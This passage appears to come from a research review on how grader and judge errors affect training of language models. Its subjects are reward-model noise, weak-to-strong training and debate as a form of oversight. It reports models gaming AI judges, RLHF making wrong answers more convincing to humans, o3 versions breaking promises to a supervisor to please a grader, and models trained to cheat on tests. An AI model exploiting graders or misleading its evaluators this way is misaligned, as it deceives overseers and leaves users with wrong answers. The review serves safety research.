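Gupta and Joshi also give a formula for random errors. If a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *r* of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

1 − *a* − *r*

With 20% errors of each kind, the difference is 0.6, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. At 50% of each, it learns nothing, and above 50% it learns in the wrong direction.

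In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Each reversal applied to every answer to a question, so the errors were not random across attempts. But nothing distinguished the affected questions from the others, so the model had no general rule to learn. Tolerance for these errors varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed.

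Reward models can also tolerate random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 80.4% on a benchmark, close to the score of a model trained on the original labels. A model trained on entirely random labels scored 53.2%, about the same as guessing.

AI judges often make the more harmful kind of error, which is accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, an AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another study, the judge tended to accept any text that opened like the start of a line of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

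### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback (RLHF) could make wrong answers harder for people to detect. Judges had three to ten minutes per answer. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a story and 18.3% on programs, although the models had not become more accurate.

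Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the study's code. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and it didn't give the reward model any of the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and instead learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the study's three setups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They still consider the risk plausible but think the original study exaggerated its size.

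Newer experiments with AI judges give better evidence that training can make errors more convincing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems and trained it on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. An untrained copy of the judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 91% of those it gave afterwards. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A panel of judges from three families, which had to agree unanimously, accepted 55%, up from 44%. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate hardly changed and the model's accuracy rose by three percentage points.

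The model's accuracy was so low because Zhou had it answer without much reasoning. With reasoning, the model was right on 76–88% of problems, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 to 13 points because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. The judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself. When Jin and colleagues asked small models to retry questions the models had already got wrong, they usually repeated their mistakes. Answering first therefore helps when the judge can solve the problem, but it doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks.

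Better judges are harder to fool, but training against them may still not improve the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against several judges. When the smaller model was trained against a judge with one billion parameters, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a seven-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. This stronger judge accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Rewarding right answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but didn't clearly help the smaller one, so the judge only partly explains why the smaller model didn't improve.

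### Models that side with the grader

A model can learn a grader's errors without having any concept of a grader. It may also learn to work out what the grader will reward, which is harder to detect because the model behaves just as its developers want whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

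| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, though the trend varied by test. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased the effect of the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 points.

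The o3 results come from a single training run, and safety training might have changed them. But they suggest another danger of skewed ratings. A model that thinks about its grader could exploit a weakness it has read about or guessed, even if no rating had ever rewarded it for doing so. It couldn't exploit random errors this way, because it couldn't predict them.

### Learning from a weaker model

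Developers can also train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which is called weak-to-strong training. The strong model sometimes becomes more accurate than the weaker one because it doesn't necessarily copy all of the weaker model's errors.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for simple linear students. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how well it teaches. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), also a theoretical study of linear models, likewise finds that a student can filter out much of its teacher's random error, but that the teacher's blind spots limit what the student can learn.

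Comparing several teachers doesn't reveal an error they all share, but Li and Cai show that a few trusted labels can supply the missing information. In their setting, the number of labels needed to choose between teachers depends on how many teachers there are and how their labels differ, not on how complex the student is.

Experiments by Goel and colleagues fit this theory. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets and found that students gained more when their mistakes were less like the teacher's, as measured by CAPA. They think such students gain more by combining the teacher's knowledge with their own. The result is a correlation, so other differences between the pairs or datasets may also have contributed.

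A student can also become confident where its teacher was unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, compared four training methods on two sets of human preferences about harmless answers. The share of the student's errors in which the student was confident and the teacher was close to undecided ranged from 0.2% to 45.7%. The student may become confident in these cases because a label records only which answer the teacher preferred, so a 51% preference produces the same label as a 99% one.

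This share tended to be higher when the student's confidence varied more between answers (a correlation of 0.93). Osooli and colleagues call that spread "variance", but it isn't the variance between repeated attempts at one task. They suggest using the spread as an early warning, but the correlation comes from only eight combinations of method and dataset, all using Llama models, so it still needs to be confirmed. They also call these errors "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't show intent to deceive.

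### Systematic human error in debate

Debate is a proposal for judging answers that people can't check unaided. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. Proponents hope the attacker will point out a flaw the judge would have missed. In the theoretical versions, the debate narrows a hard question to smaller ones that a person can answer.

Asking several times helps if people make random errors on these small questions. But if they consistently get some questions wrong, the debaters can learn to steer the debate towards those questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, by Hilton and Irving for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), discusses this problem.

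Hilton and Irving's remedy assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may replace the human answers to up to that share of questions with whatever he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human answers that might be wrong. A list of all the answers Bob would replace would be too long, so they suggest freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions would show whether it replaces too many answers.

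The UK AISI post and the comments on it raise several difficulties:

- **The share depends on the questions.** People might be wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but on most of the strange ones that trained debaters lead them to. Hilton and Irving raise this problem themselves.
- **Bob may have too much power.** All the human answers that bear on one dispute may make up less than 1% of possible questions. A commenter points out that Bob could then overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose even when she is right.
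- **Nobody knows how to set ε.** The same commenter asks how to measure human error on questions without known answers. One reply suggests having expert teams spend more time on some of them. Another is to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but that sets ε by what is practical rather than by what is safe.
- **The frozen copy has to plan ahead.** It would need to have worked out which answers to overrule before the debate reaches them, and Hilton and Irving don't yet know how to avoid this.

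*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Irving and other UK AISI researchers, argues that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without any intent to sabotage, because human judgment of such work is systematically flawed. In a post of the same title, they add that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten experiments that all rely on one mistaken assumption may look like ten separate reasons to trust a model.

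### Remedies tested so far

Hilton and Irving's protocol is a theoretical proposal without an experiment. So is the suggestion in *Can we trust the judge?* to model human biases and use the models when training the debaters. The post also cites a proposal to hold Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws that a human judge might miss.

Researchers have tested simpler forms of debate, but with AI judges and on problems with known answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a critic to help a weak judge assess a stronger model's programs and answers to logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, the judge's verdicts improved, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view instead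 of checking it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Without a second debater, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With one, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Debate therefore closed nearly half of the gap between 72.6% and the 77.3% reached by rewarding right answers directly.

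This worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's criticism. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem but also prevented Bob from explaining complicated flaws. Debate had given the model a new way to exploit the judge's bias, and the researchers could fix this only because they had noticed the bias.

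Positive results with human judges may not carry over to stronger models either. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods seemed to help people judge AI answers. The judges knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.
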